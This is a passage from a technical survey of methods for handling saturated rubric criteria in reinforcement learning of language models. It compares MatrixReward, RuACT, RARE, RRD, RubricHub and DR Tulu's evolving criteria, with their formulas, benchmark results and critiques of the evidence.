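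A judge that compares two answers can prefer one even when both pass. MatrixReward has the judge compare every pair of answers on each criterion and either pick the one that meets it better or declare a tie. An answer's win rate on a criterion is its share of wins against the other answers, with a tie counting as half a win. These win rates form a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion.

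The method gives more weight to criteria on which win rates vary, and less to those whose win rates closely track another criterion's. It combines these weights with the ones assigned by the rubric's writer. It then builds two imaginary answers, one with the best win rate found on each criterion and one with the worst. A real answer's reward is

distance from the worst / (distance from the best + distance from the worst)

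In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer questions by searching. They keep the original reward, which is based on how closely the final answer matches the correct one, and add a second. Under the original reward, an agent that searches efficiently can receive the same score as one that reaches the same answer by luck after many detours.

ARBOR keeps a shared pool of criteria about the search process, such as how well the agent uses evidence. A language model drafts them by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same question. ARBOR accepts a draft only if it separates those attempts and its scores correlate with correctness. The model then merges the accepted drafts into general criteria. At each step, a judge compares selected pairs of attempts on two criteria from the pool. ARBOR removes a criterion if attempts repeatedly score about the same on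 it, or if its scores stop correlating with correctness.

The table compares judge calls for eight answers and five criteria, with one call per verdict unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | Judge calls for each group used | Can separate answers with identical verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial rewards, POW3R or variance weighting | 40 | No |
| Rubric Response Theory | 40, or about 20 with half the criteria | No |
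| Dynamic sampling, if 24.5% of groups tie | 53 on average | No |
| Doubling the group to 16 answers | 80 | No |
| Alternating between classes | 8 per criterion in the current class | No |
| MatrixReward, one criterion per call | 140 | Yes |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 28 | Yes |
| Rubric plus a second reward with two shared criteria | 40, plus up to 56 comparisons | Yes |

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rubrics with three to five criteria. MatrixReward averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.77 for GRPO and 56.09 for DAPO. Asking about all the criteria in one call lowered its average by only 0.79 points. When the method built its matrix from separate scores for each answer instead of comparisons between answers, the average fell to 57.86. The comparisons therefore account for 5.2 of the 8.3 points gained over GRPO, more than the weighting and the distance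 formula.

That total probably overstates the improvement in quality. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged both the training and the test answers. About 65% of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 63.85 to 85.35, and that benchmark itself compares answers in pairs. Scores on WildBench and WritingBench rose by only 1.7 points each.

Comparisons can also exaggerate trivial differences. Before MatrixReward measures how much win rates vary, it rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. If the judge declares 27 ties and one win among eight answers, the rescaled column has a standard deviation of 0.25, not far below the 0.33 for a complete ranking. One doubtful preference can therefore give a criterion substantial weight. The final distances use the original win rates, which limits the damage as long as other criteria show larger differences, but a saturated group may have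 no such criteria.

ARBOR produced differing rewards in up to 42% of the groups that would otherwise have tied. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.1% accuracy on four sets of questions with ARBOR, compared with 56.9% with GRPO and 56.7% with DAPO. Requiring criteria to track correctness gives some protection against rewarding arbitrary preferences. But Liu and colleagues can check whether criteria meet this requirement only where correctness varies, so in a tied group they have to assume that the same search habits are still better.

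That assumption matters a lot. ARBOR multiplies the second reward by a small coefficient, but in a tied group, dividing by the spread cancels the coefficient, as with the prediction bonus described earlier. A developer who adds a second reward to a saturated rubric would face the same problem, and could limit it by skipping the division in tied groups.

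## Subdividing or replacing the criteria that every answer passes

When answers that meet the same criteria still differ in quality, the developer can change only the saturated criteria. *RuACT* subdivides a saturated criterion into narrower ones. RARE, the method that Tian and colleagues used for video scripts, replaces it with a new criterion, which can be about something else. Both make the change during training, in response to the current group of answers.

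### How RuACT subdivides a criterion

The method takes up to three saturated criteria per prompt, called parents. A language model reads the prompt and the parent's text, but not the answers, and writes up to five narrower candidate criteria, called children. Each child must stay within the parent's aim and name one specific detail that a stronger answer should include. In an example from the instructions, the parent requires rapid treatment of suspected bacterial meningitis, and one child requires the answer to say that antibiotics shouldn't wait for a lumbar puncture or a scan.

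The training judge then applies each candidate to the eight current answers. A candidate qualifies if some answers pass it and others fail. If too few qualify, the language model tries again with feedback on the rejected candidates, but still without seeing the answers. At most three children per prompt count toward the reward.

A parent and its children share the parent's original weight. If parent j has m children, it contributes this amount to the reward of answer i:

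(wⱼ/Z) × [(1 − λ)eᵢⱼ + (λ/m) Σₖ eᵢⱼₖ]

Here eᵢⱼₖ is 1 if answer i passes child k and 0 if not, and λ, the children's share of the weight, is 0.5. Suppose the parent is worth 5 of a rubric's 14 points and has two children. An answer that passes both earns 5/14 = 0.357, the same as before. An answer that passes only one earns 5/14 × 0.75 = 0.268, and one that passes neither earns 5/14 × 0.5 = 0.179.

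The children can therefore move the reward by at most 0.179, as much as a criterion worth 2.5 points. This limit matters when other criteria distinguish the answers. But in a group that would otherwise tie, λ cancels, as ARBOR's coefficient does, and the children alone determine the update.

*RuACT* gives an example about the muscles used in breathing out. All eight answers passed a criterion about the abdominal muscles raising pressure in the abdomen. Its three child criteria covered the external oblique, the internal oblique and the transversus abdominis. Two answers passed all three, two passed only those for the internal oblique and the transversus abdominis, and four passed none.

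Some of these verdicts look like judge errors. One answer passed the third child by saying that the transversus abdominis contracts to increase abdominal pressure, "helping push the diaphragm up", but another that described the same contraction as "assisting in expelling air" failed. The last two children got identical verdicts on all eight answers, so they acted as one criterion with double weight. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a stricter rule for subdividing, under which each child must be able to fail while the others pass.

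Like dynamic sampling, the selection step doesn't filter out judge errors. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, independently of one another, a child criterion that all eight answers meet will appear to separate them 34% of the time. But the separation wasn't only an accident of one sample, because when the researchers chose children using one set of answers and tested them on new ones, the measure of variation in the verdicts averaged 0.365 for the children and 0.053 for the parents.

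### What subdividing achieved

The full method also teaches the policy to meet unreachable criteria, so only the results for subdividing alone are relevant to saturation. The table gives average scores on four medical and science benchmarks. The last column gives a second judge's scores for the same answers.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.04 | 56.52 | 55.95 |
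| Subdividing only | 46.98 | 57.34 | 57.06 |
| Teaching only | 46.29 | 57.59 | 56.99 |
| Both | 47.17 | 59.12 | 58.62 |

Subdividing alone added 1.94 points for the smaller model and 0.82 for the larger one. For the larger model, that is almost the same as the gain from simple reweighting, which needs no new criteria. The full method gained 2.60 points, nearly half of it from ResearchQA, a set of science questions on which the score rose from 64.82 to 69.44. Subdividing alone scored 64.62 on these questions and teaching alone scored 66.12, so neither part explains the rise by itself. Each method was trained only once, so some of the rise may be luck.

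The researchers tested more directly whether the policy learned the finer requirements. They took 1,954 criteria that were saturated for the untrained model and wrote one fixed set of children for them. The policy trained with subdividing passed these children 3.16 percentage points more often than the GRPO policy. But teaching alone produced a gain of 1.81 points without rewarding children, so over half of the improvement could reflect generally fuller answers. Each child adds a detail to include, which favors long answers, and answers did grow longer under the full method.

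Useful children were also hard to find. Of the 93,523 candidates that the judge checked, 64.10% got the same verdict on all eight answers, and the method kept only 21.06%. Most of the remaining 15% were probably dropped because they exceeded the limit of three. The share of candidates that every answer passed rose from 43.49% to 54.00% during training, so the supposedly harder requirements that the language model wrote were also becoming too easy.

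When the researchers kept child criteria without checking that they separated the answers, the average on the two medical benchmarks fell from 47.14 to 46.75. We would expect a small loss, since a child criterion that every answer passes only takes weight from the ones that separate them.

Narrower criteria can reward partial progress, but if a criterion is unreachable, meaning no sampled answer meets it, the update has no example of the required behavior to reinforce. *RuACT* therefore adds up to three unreachable criteria to the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy. If an answer written with the criteria in view outscores every ordinary answer, which happened in 44.86% of attempts, *RuACT* trains the policy, which sees only the original prompt, to match the copy's predictions for each token. Of the 931 criteria tracked that were unreachable at first, 42.86% were met by at least one of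 eight answers by the end of training under the full method, compared with 35.02% under GRPO.

### How RARE replaces a criterion

Most criteria in RARE have several score levels, from zero to a fixed maximum. RARE can replace a criterion only if all eight scripts get the maximum on it. Criteria on which every script scores low stay in the rubric, because the policy may still have to learn what they require.

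GPT-5.4 reads the request, the eight scripts, and the judge's scores and reasons. It chooses up to three eligible criteria and replaces each with a new one, based on a difference between the scripts that the remaining criteria don't cover. It must define every score level, and it can't use names or plot details from the scripts, because the new criteria must also work for later scripts. The limit of three rarely mattered, since only 6% of updates had more than three saturated criteria.

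The judge then scores the same eight scripts on the replacements, and RARE recalculates the rewards before updating the policy:

new reward = (scores on replacements + existing scores on other criteria) / total points available

Each replacement has the same maximum as the criterion it replaces, so the total points available never change. Suppose a saturated criterion is worth 5 points out of 14, and three scripts score 5, 3 and 0 on its replacement. The saturated criterion added 0.357 to every script's reward, while the replacement adds 0.357, 0.214 and 0. The largest gap is twice what RuACT's children could create, because the replacement gets the original criterion's whole weight. The replacement also stays in the rubric for the next time the request comes up.

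RARE's replacements gave the eight scripts different scores in 78.2% of 3,336 updates, while only about 36% of RuACT's candidates separated the answers. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because a RARE update can contain three criteria with several levels each, but RARE probably also benefits from letting its writer see the answers.

### The video-script experiment

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write scripts for three kinds of video (2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action), with a separate training run for each kind and 5,393 requests in total. They tested three instructions for writing replacement criteria. The first called for criteria that reward desired qualities, the second for criteria that give full marks for avoiding a flaw seen in the current scripts, and the third allowed both. GPT-5.4 graded scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures,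 including causal logic and whether a crew could film the shots. Scores for trained models are averages of four runs.

| Training | Average score out of 100 | Difference from static rubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.66 | −8.32 |
| Static rubric for each request | 71.98 | |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 73.96 | +1.98 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 | +2.65 |
| Replacements penalize observed flaws | 75.80 | +3.82 |

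Penalizing flaws added nearly half as many points as rubric training had already gained. The improvement was similar for all three kinds of video, at 3.55 to 4.02 points. A static rubric shared by every request for the same kind of video scored 72.81, slightly better than a separate one for each request, so the gain over the best static rubric is 2.99 points.

GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the test scripts, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. But people also preferred the flaw-based version in blind comparisons, so those biases are unlikely to explain the whole gain. On two other writing tasks, with one run each, the same method raised scores from 8.26 to 8.34 on a 10-point scale and from 4.15 to 4.26 on a 5-point scale.

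### Why penalizing flaws might work better

One possible reason is that a flaw can be fixed in many ways. If a criterion penalizes unexplained events in a ghost story, any good explanation satisfies it, while a criterion that rewards a particular quality may steer every script toward the same solution. Tian and colleagues designed the flaw criteria with this advantage in mind but didn't test it separately.

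Flaw criteria also separated scripts better. They produced different scores in 78.2% of updates, compared with 67.5% for criteria about desired qualities. Among criteria tracked into the second pass through the data, 24.5% of flaw criteria had saturated, compared with 34.1% of criteria about desired qualities. Those figures come from different training runs. In 1,371 updates that contained both kinds, and so scored the same scripts on each, scores on flaw criteria had 19.4% more variance.

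However, better separation can't be the whole explanation. The runs with both kinds of criteria separated scripts in 76.4% of updates, almost as often as the flaw-only runs, but finished 1.17 points lower. Their criteria also saturated again slightly more often than the criteria about desired qualities, yet their scripts were better.

A third possibility is that flaw criteria correct an imbalance in ordinary rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analyzed rewards an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something. During training, the share of criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first kind and fell by 2.0 for the second. They note that this correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance makes answers worse. If it does, adding a penalty may help more than adding another desired quality, because the penalty covers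 something the rubric neglects.

If this explanation is right, the advantage may depend on the task. A script can include everything the user asked for and still fail because its scenes contradict each other. In medicine, the most serious problem may be a missing warning, which a developer can describe equally well as a flaw or a missing quality. Nobody has compared the three instructions on medical prompts.

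The usual risk with negative criteria is that an answer can pass by saying very little. RARE reduces this risk by requiring the flaw to be present in a current script. Its initial rubrics also check how much content the script contains.

### Two evolving-rubric methods that scored below static rubrics

Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods to video scripts. Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which revises a shared rubric, scored 71.61, or 1.20 points below the shared static rubric. RLER, the method behind *DR Tulu*, writes new criteria for each prompt by comparing answers. It scored 70.37, or 1.61 points below static rubrics specific to each request.

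These results show that new criteria can make training worse, even when they come from the same model that wrote RARE's replacements. Tian and colleagues argue that other evolving methods can discard criteria that are still useful. That can't fully explain the RLER result, because their version of RLER always kept the initial criteria.

Dilution is a more likely cause. The adapted RLER could keep up to five added criteria from the previous visit and add up to five more, all of which counted toward the total. If a rubric began with six criteria and every criterion had the same maximum, the original six could hold as little as 37.5% (6/16) of the points. RARE's replacements take weight only from criteria that weren't affecting the update.

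The experiment is much weaker evidence of how good MPO and RLER are in general. RLER's designers built it for long research reports, and the team that adapted it here was testing a competing method. Training made only two passes through the requests, so RLER could reuse the criteria it had selected for a request only once. Because RARE differs from both methods in several ways, the scores can't show which difference matters most.

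### Subdividing criteria before training

A developer can also make a rubric more demanding before training begins. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A language model reads a prompt and eight sample answers, usually four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first rubric. Whenever more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones. RRD therefore subdivides many criteria that still distinguish between answers, as well as saturated ones.

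Two filters check the new criteria. The first removes any criterion that favors an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. This filter can remove good criteria on topics where the stronger model behaves worse, for example by showing too little caution, so Shen and colleagues recommend switching it off there. The second removes criteria that mostly repeat or contradict existing ones. The process stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposed criteria for a prompt. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

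The case for more criteria rests on a bound on how often a rubric prefers the worse of two answers. If all m criteria have equal weight and are equally informative, then

probability of error ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

where μ measures how strongly each criterion favors the better answer, σ is the noise in its verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. With no correlation, going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the exponent. With a correlation of 0.2, the exponent grows by only 31%, and no number of further criteria could add more than another 20%.

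RRD therefore adjusts for correlation by calculating the weights as Σ^(−1/2) × **1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts and **1** is a column of ones. If three criteria each have a variance of 1, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent of both, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The correlated pair counts for about one and a half criteria instead of two.

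With GPT-4o as judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 55.6% without a rubric and 66.8% with a rubric written in one pass from the same sample answers. Subdividing and filtering raised it to 70.0%, and adding the correlation-based weights raised it to 73.3%. The published gain of 17.7 points is measured against using no rubric. Subdividing and filtering account for 3.2 of those points, or about 11 of the 350 pairs of answers tested. The quality of the sample answers mattered more, since accuracy with the full method fell to 60.3% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini as a source of samples.

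Shen and colleagues then trained two policies on 4,000 everyday prompts. The table compares the three rubrics on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, and the hard portion of HealthBench.

| Policy and test | One-pass rubric | Subdivided, equal weights | Subdivided, correlation-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 79.2 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen Bench | 66.9 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
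| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 59.3 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 47.2 | 47.6 | 49.3 |

Subdividing and filtering account for about two points on general tasks and less than one on medical ones. Training rewards rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for other rubrics. This is weak evidence of better learning because each run measured reward with its own rubric, and rewards start lower under a stricter rubric, which leaves more room to improve.

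The training used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the reward spread, so a rubric that separates answers more widely also produces larger updates. A developer using ordinary GRPO may see a smaller benefit. The finished rubric is fixed, so it can saturate later. A small policy may also be unable to meet a criterion that only two of eight answers from much larger models meet.

### Cost, drift and forgotten requirements

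Replacing criteria in the video-script runs added only 7.8% to the total number of calls. Each update needed one call to write the replacements and one to score them. If saturation were as common as in *RuACT*, the increase would be about 22%.

*RuACT* doesn't report its number of calls. If its 93,523 candidates came from one full run of 12,800 groups, the judge checked about seven per group on top of an average of 9.6 original criteria, or roughly three quarters more verdicts. The candidates also had to be generated. RRD writes its extra criteria before training, but a longer rubric requires more computation at every later step. With one judge call per criterion, a group of eight answers needs 160 calls for 20 criteria, compared with 59 for 7.4.

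Subdividing a criterion should keep the rubric closer to its original aim than replacing it would, because each new criterion has to serve the original's purpose. That requirement also means subdividing can miss qualities the original criteria didn't cover. In the earlier warfarin example, subdividing could turn "recommends a repeat brain scan" into a requirement to say which findings should delay the drug. But the better answer's most useful feature was a date to restart the drug, which no criterion asked for, so subdividing might never reward it. A replacement criterion could, because it is based on the difference between the answers.

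If the rules for subdividing are loose, the criteria can still drift from the user's request. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a user asked for a sales email, as short as possible, about making online shops load faster. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on technical detail. The final rubric had 30. It rewarded case studies, statistics, a metaphor and the names of specific technologies, and it replaced the word limit with a general preference for concise language, so an email that met all 30 criteria would not be what the user asked for.

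RRD's overlap filter may encourage this. Under its instructions, a criterion is a repeat if it only narrows an existing one, as a child criterion faithful to its parent does. If the parent is still on the list, the proposals most likely to pass the filter are those that introduce new subjects.

MetaRubric, by Fan and Yoon, takes the opposite approach. It permits clarifying an ambiguous criterion but not adding or weakening a requirement. This helps when a criterion looks saturated because the judge reads it too generously, but not when the answers actually meet the requirement and differ in some other way.

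Forgetting is the main risk of replacement. If a new criterion replaces the one about the bicarbonate formula, later answers that omit the formula lose no reward. In the video-script runs, later scripts still met most of the old requirements, but a rare safety requirement might be forgotten more easily. RuACT's method keeps the parent criterion at half weight while its children are active. If any answer in a group fails the parent, the parent is no longer saturated and returns to full weight for that group.

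Developers can introduce new criteria without this risk in two other ways. *SERPO* (2026) ranks criteria for removal if they give every answer the same score or give weaker answers higher scores, but it can restore them later. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds a criterion only if the current rubric misses every failure found in a pair of answers and gives both answers the same verdicts. Adding criteria keeps the old requirements, but it makes the rubric longer and reduces the weight of each original criterion.

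Subdividing is safer for requirements that must never lapse, such as a drug dose or a warning. Replacement suits general checks, such as whether a story includes the requested characters, especially if the developer still regularly tests new answers against the old criteria.

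## Writing harder criteria by comparing strong answers

A developer can also look for harder criteria by starting from good answers instead of from a saturated criterion. The developer has a language model compare two or more good answers to the same prompt and identify what makes one better, then turns that difference into a criterion a judge can check. The developer then discards criteria that repeat existing ones or fail to separate the policy's answers.

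Once a criterion saturates, RARE writes a harder one by comparing the policy's own scripts. The methods below don't require saturation first, and they differ mainly in which answers they compare.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tenant in the United States asks what to do about a landlord who hasn't returned a deposit six weeks after the tenant moved out. One criterion, worth 4 of the rubric's 14 points, is "Recommends contacting the landlord in writing". All eight of the policy's answers meet every criterion, so they all score 14.

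The developer collects two answers from stronger models, both of which recommend a letter. One adds that the letter should give a payment date and that the legal deadline for returning deposits varies by state. The other has clear headings. A language model proposes four criteria, and the judge applies them to the policy's eight answers. For each criterion that isn't a repeat, another model adds the missing feature to a strong answer, and a judge decides whether the answer has improved.

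| Proposed criterion | Policy answers that pass | Effect of adding the feature | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends sending a letter | 8 of 8 | Not tested | Reject as a repeat |
| Tells the tenant to set a date for payment | 3 of 8 | Better answer | Keep |
| Says the legal deadline varies by state | 0 of 8 | Better answer | Hold until some answers pass |
| Uses headings | 5 of 8 | No improvement | Reject as style |

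If the payment date is worth 4 points, three answers score 18 out of 18 and the other five score 14. The advantages, previously zero for all eight answers, become +1.29 for the three and −0.77 for the five.

The headings criterion would have passed a check that only tested whether it separated the answers. A criterion that five of eight answers meet produces the same variance as one that three meet, so variance alone can't distinguish a useful requirement from a formatting habit.

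### Which answers to compare

When two answers differ widely in quality, it is easy to tell which is better, but comparing them tends to produce easy criteria. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues compare preferred answers with rejected ones, often the best and worst available. In one example, a user asks for the negative of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". One resulting criterion is that the answer keeps the original meaning while negating it, which a capable policy would nearly always do.

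Because each pair has a known winner, Liu and colleagues can discard a rubric if a model that applies it picks the wrong answer. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best earlier model of similar size. Pairs with a wide gap in quality suit a reward model that has to judge both good and bad answers, but they are less useful for a policy that no longer produces bad ones.

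A language model can write a harder criterion by comparing two strong answers, but the answers usually come without a preference label. The model then has to judge which one is better, which becomes more difficult as the answers get closer in quality.

The developer also has to choose whether to compare stronger models' answers or the policy's own. Stronger models' answers can contain improvements that the policy never produces, but criteria based on them may be unreachable, like the one about state deadlines. Criteria based on the policy's own answers are more likely to be informative now, but they can't describe an improvement that none of those answers contains.

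### Why errors among the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for concentrating on strong answers. A common training objective rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the starting policy, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.5.

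Now let an answer's true quality be the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but may be in the wrong order, and let q(u) be the true quality of an answer with reward u. The trained policy's expected win rate against the starting policy is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high rewards. For β = 0.1, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90.0%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers it only to 89.8%, while reversing the better half lowers it to 59.5%.

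The formula assumes that rewards don't tie, but the same ideal solution shows the effect of a saturated rubric. If the best 30% of the starting policy's answers all get full marks, training can't change their probabilities relative to one another. The win rate then can't exceed 85%, the average percentile of those answers, however strongly the developer optimizes.

Real GRPO runs don't reach this ideal solution, so the argument shows where a rubric most needs to be accurate but not how much a particular improvement will help.

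### Refining a rubric with the two best answers

Zhang and colleagues begin with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. In each round, a judge scores a pool of answers under the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then reads the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to distinguish them, by adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria.

In one example, both answers correctly diagnose a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. Under the revised rubric, they score 25 and 22 out of 27. The gap comes from a 2-point criterion about urgent imaging and a 1-point criterion about which other nerves the clot may affect. But the lower-scoring answer clearly explains how the infection spread from the tear sac, and it gets no extra credit for this under the revised rubric. The instructions to GPT-4.1 don't identify the better answer, and the workflow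 doesn't separately test whether the new criteria favor it.

The researchers compared sources of answers by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts. In the table, the weaker model is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger one is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

| How the rubric was written | Win rate | HealthBench |
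|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one pair from the weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one pair from the stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four pairs from a pool of 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

HealthBench scores are better evidence than the win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Stronger answers, more rounds and a more varied pool each added 1.6 to 2.5 points on HealthBench. In finance, the full method raised the score on a professional benchmark from 26.9% to 30.2%, but the varied pool accounted for only 0.6 points of that gain.

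In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubric or a rubric refined using a single pair of answers peaked early and then got worse. Refining the rubric with four varied pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each medical rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the original rubric to 49.2% with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.9% with the varied pool. These figures are below 50% because ties count as errors. Breaking ties at random would therefore raise agreement, since half of the broken ties would match GPT-4.1's preference. If the original rubric tied on at least 18% of the pairs, random tie-breaking could explain the whole increase. The HealthBench gains are more convincing evidence that the new criteria reward quality.

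### RubricHub: hardening 110,000 rubrics

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison as the last step in building a large public dataset. First, several models write rubrics for a prompt, each guided by a reference answer and a set of principles. A model then merges these rubrics, removing only criteria that mean exactly the same thing. Finally, a model reads two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that the better answer should pass and the other should fail. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case in linear time.

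The dataset has about 110,000 prompts, with 27% from medicine and 27% from science. Rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria. The rubrics keep the original criteria, including the easy ones, alongside the strict ones.

Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, averages about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubrics aren't saturated. But they published the score distribution only for the finished rubrics, so it doesn't show how much the strict criteria lowered scores. Scores can also average 0.6 when there is a lot of saturation, as they did in *RuACT*.

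A better test is to train with and without the last step, hardening. For Qwen3-14B-Base, hardening raised the HealthBench score from 65.0 to 66.2 and the score on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, from 75.6 to 79.5. It contributed less than a quarter of the whole pipeline's gain over rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote by itself on HealthBench, and half of the gain on LLMEval-Med. Hardening also made the rubrics longer, so some of the benefit may come from broader coverage.

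Adding criteria that subtract points for faults lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. RARE succeeded in targeting flaws, but it awards points for avoiding them, and a judge may find that wording easier to apply.

### Comparing the current policy with an earlier one

Someone writing criteria before training can't anticipate the habits a policy picks up later. Rezaei and colleagues therefore compare the current policy's answers with those of a control model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini examines eight pairs of answers and writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses. It must base each criterion on something in one of the answers, and it can return no criteria.

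After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to a human-written rubric, which averages 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. The new criteria apply only to the current step, and the method generates new ones the next time the prompt comes up.

Comparing the two answers in the earlier limewater example could produce a useful criterion that penalizes the unnecessary remark about solubility. It could also produce one that rewards the other answer for saying the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. That is a real difference between the answers, but the criterion would reward a mistake, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

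The theoretical case for adding criteria is a limit on how far a rubric can misdirect the update. If g_U is the gradient under the true reward and g_R is the gradient under the current rubric, then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ|w|

where π is the probability the policy gives an answer, and the final sum covers the weights of the criteria missing from the rubric. Finding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs in the true reward, so it gives no protection against a false or trivial one.

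Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts. They also tested criteria that o3-mini wrote after reading one answer at a time, which helps isolate the benefit of comparing answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training rubric | Held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
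|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus comparisons with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

On the human rubrics, comparing pairs was hardly better than reading single answers. On AlpacaEval it added six or seven points, but only one or two after adjusting for length. Comparisons seem to help, but much of the unadjusted gain came with longer answers. In a separate run on expert science and mathematics prompts, the best version scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.2% for human rubrics alone, a difference of about four questions out of 198.

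### DR Tulu's pool of criteria

*DR Tulu* compares all the answers in the current group. Its method, RLER, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, RLER searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write persistent criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout. (For 4,000 prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, it keeps the rubrics that came with them.)

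RLER also maintains an active pool of criteria for each prompt. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the new answers, the sources retrieved for them and the existing criteria, then writes up to five new criteria that reward strengths or penalize faults. The judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and these scores count toward the reward. RLER then deletes every active criterion on which all the answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps a fixed number whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

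Access to search results makes the criteria more specific. About 52% of the evolving criteria named specific content an answer should include, compared with 22% of criteria a model wrote without searching. New criteria can also discourage unexpected behavior. When the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some answers contained irrelevant Python code. RLER added criteria that penalized the code, and it became less common.

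Like weighting by variance, ranking criteria by standard deviation favors those that split answers evenly over those that catch rare but serious errors. A judge's random errors can also keep a useless criterion in the pool, and RLER may delete a useful one because every answer in one group happened to pass. Persistent criteria protect the basic requirements, but they can saturate too.

In the main comparison, training without the active pool lowered the average on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened during training. By comparison, the final reinforcement learning run raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement did not depend on evolving criteria. RLER also performed worse than static rubrics when Tian and colleagues adapted it to video scripts, so its benefits may not extend to tasks without search.

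### Testing a criterion on answers written for the purpose

*Rubrics on Trial* directly tests whether meeting a new criterion makes an answer better, which none of the methods above do. The test uses two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones, then edits it so that it fails only the new one. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion, then edits it to pass. The method accepts the criterion only if a judge prefers the passing version in both pairs.

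The second pair catches unnecessary requirements. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Removing the steps from an answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which looks worse. But a strong answer written without that requirement can say that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

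Asking a model to compare two rubrics by their text is much less reliable than asking it to compare answers written to satisfy each one. When a plausible but harmful criterion was added to HealthBench rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite identified the better version 15% of the time from the text and 76% of the time from the answers.

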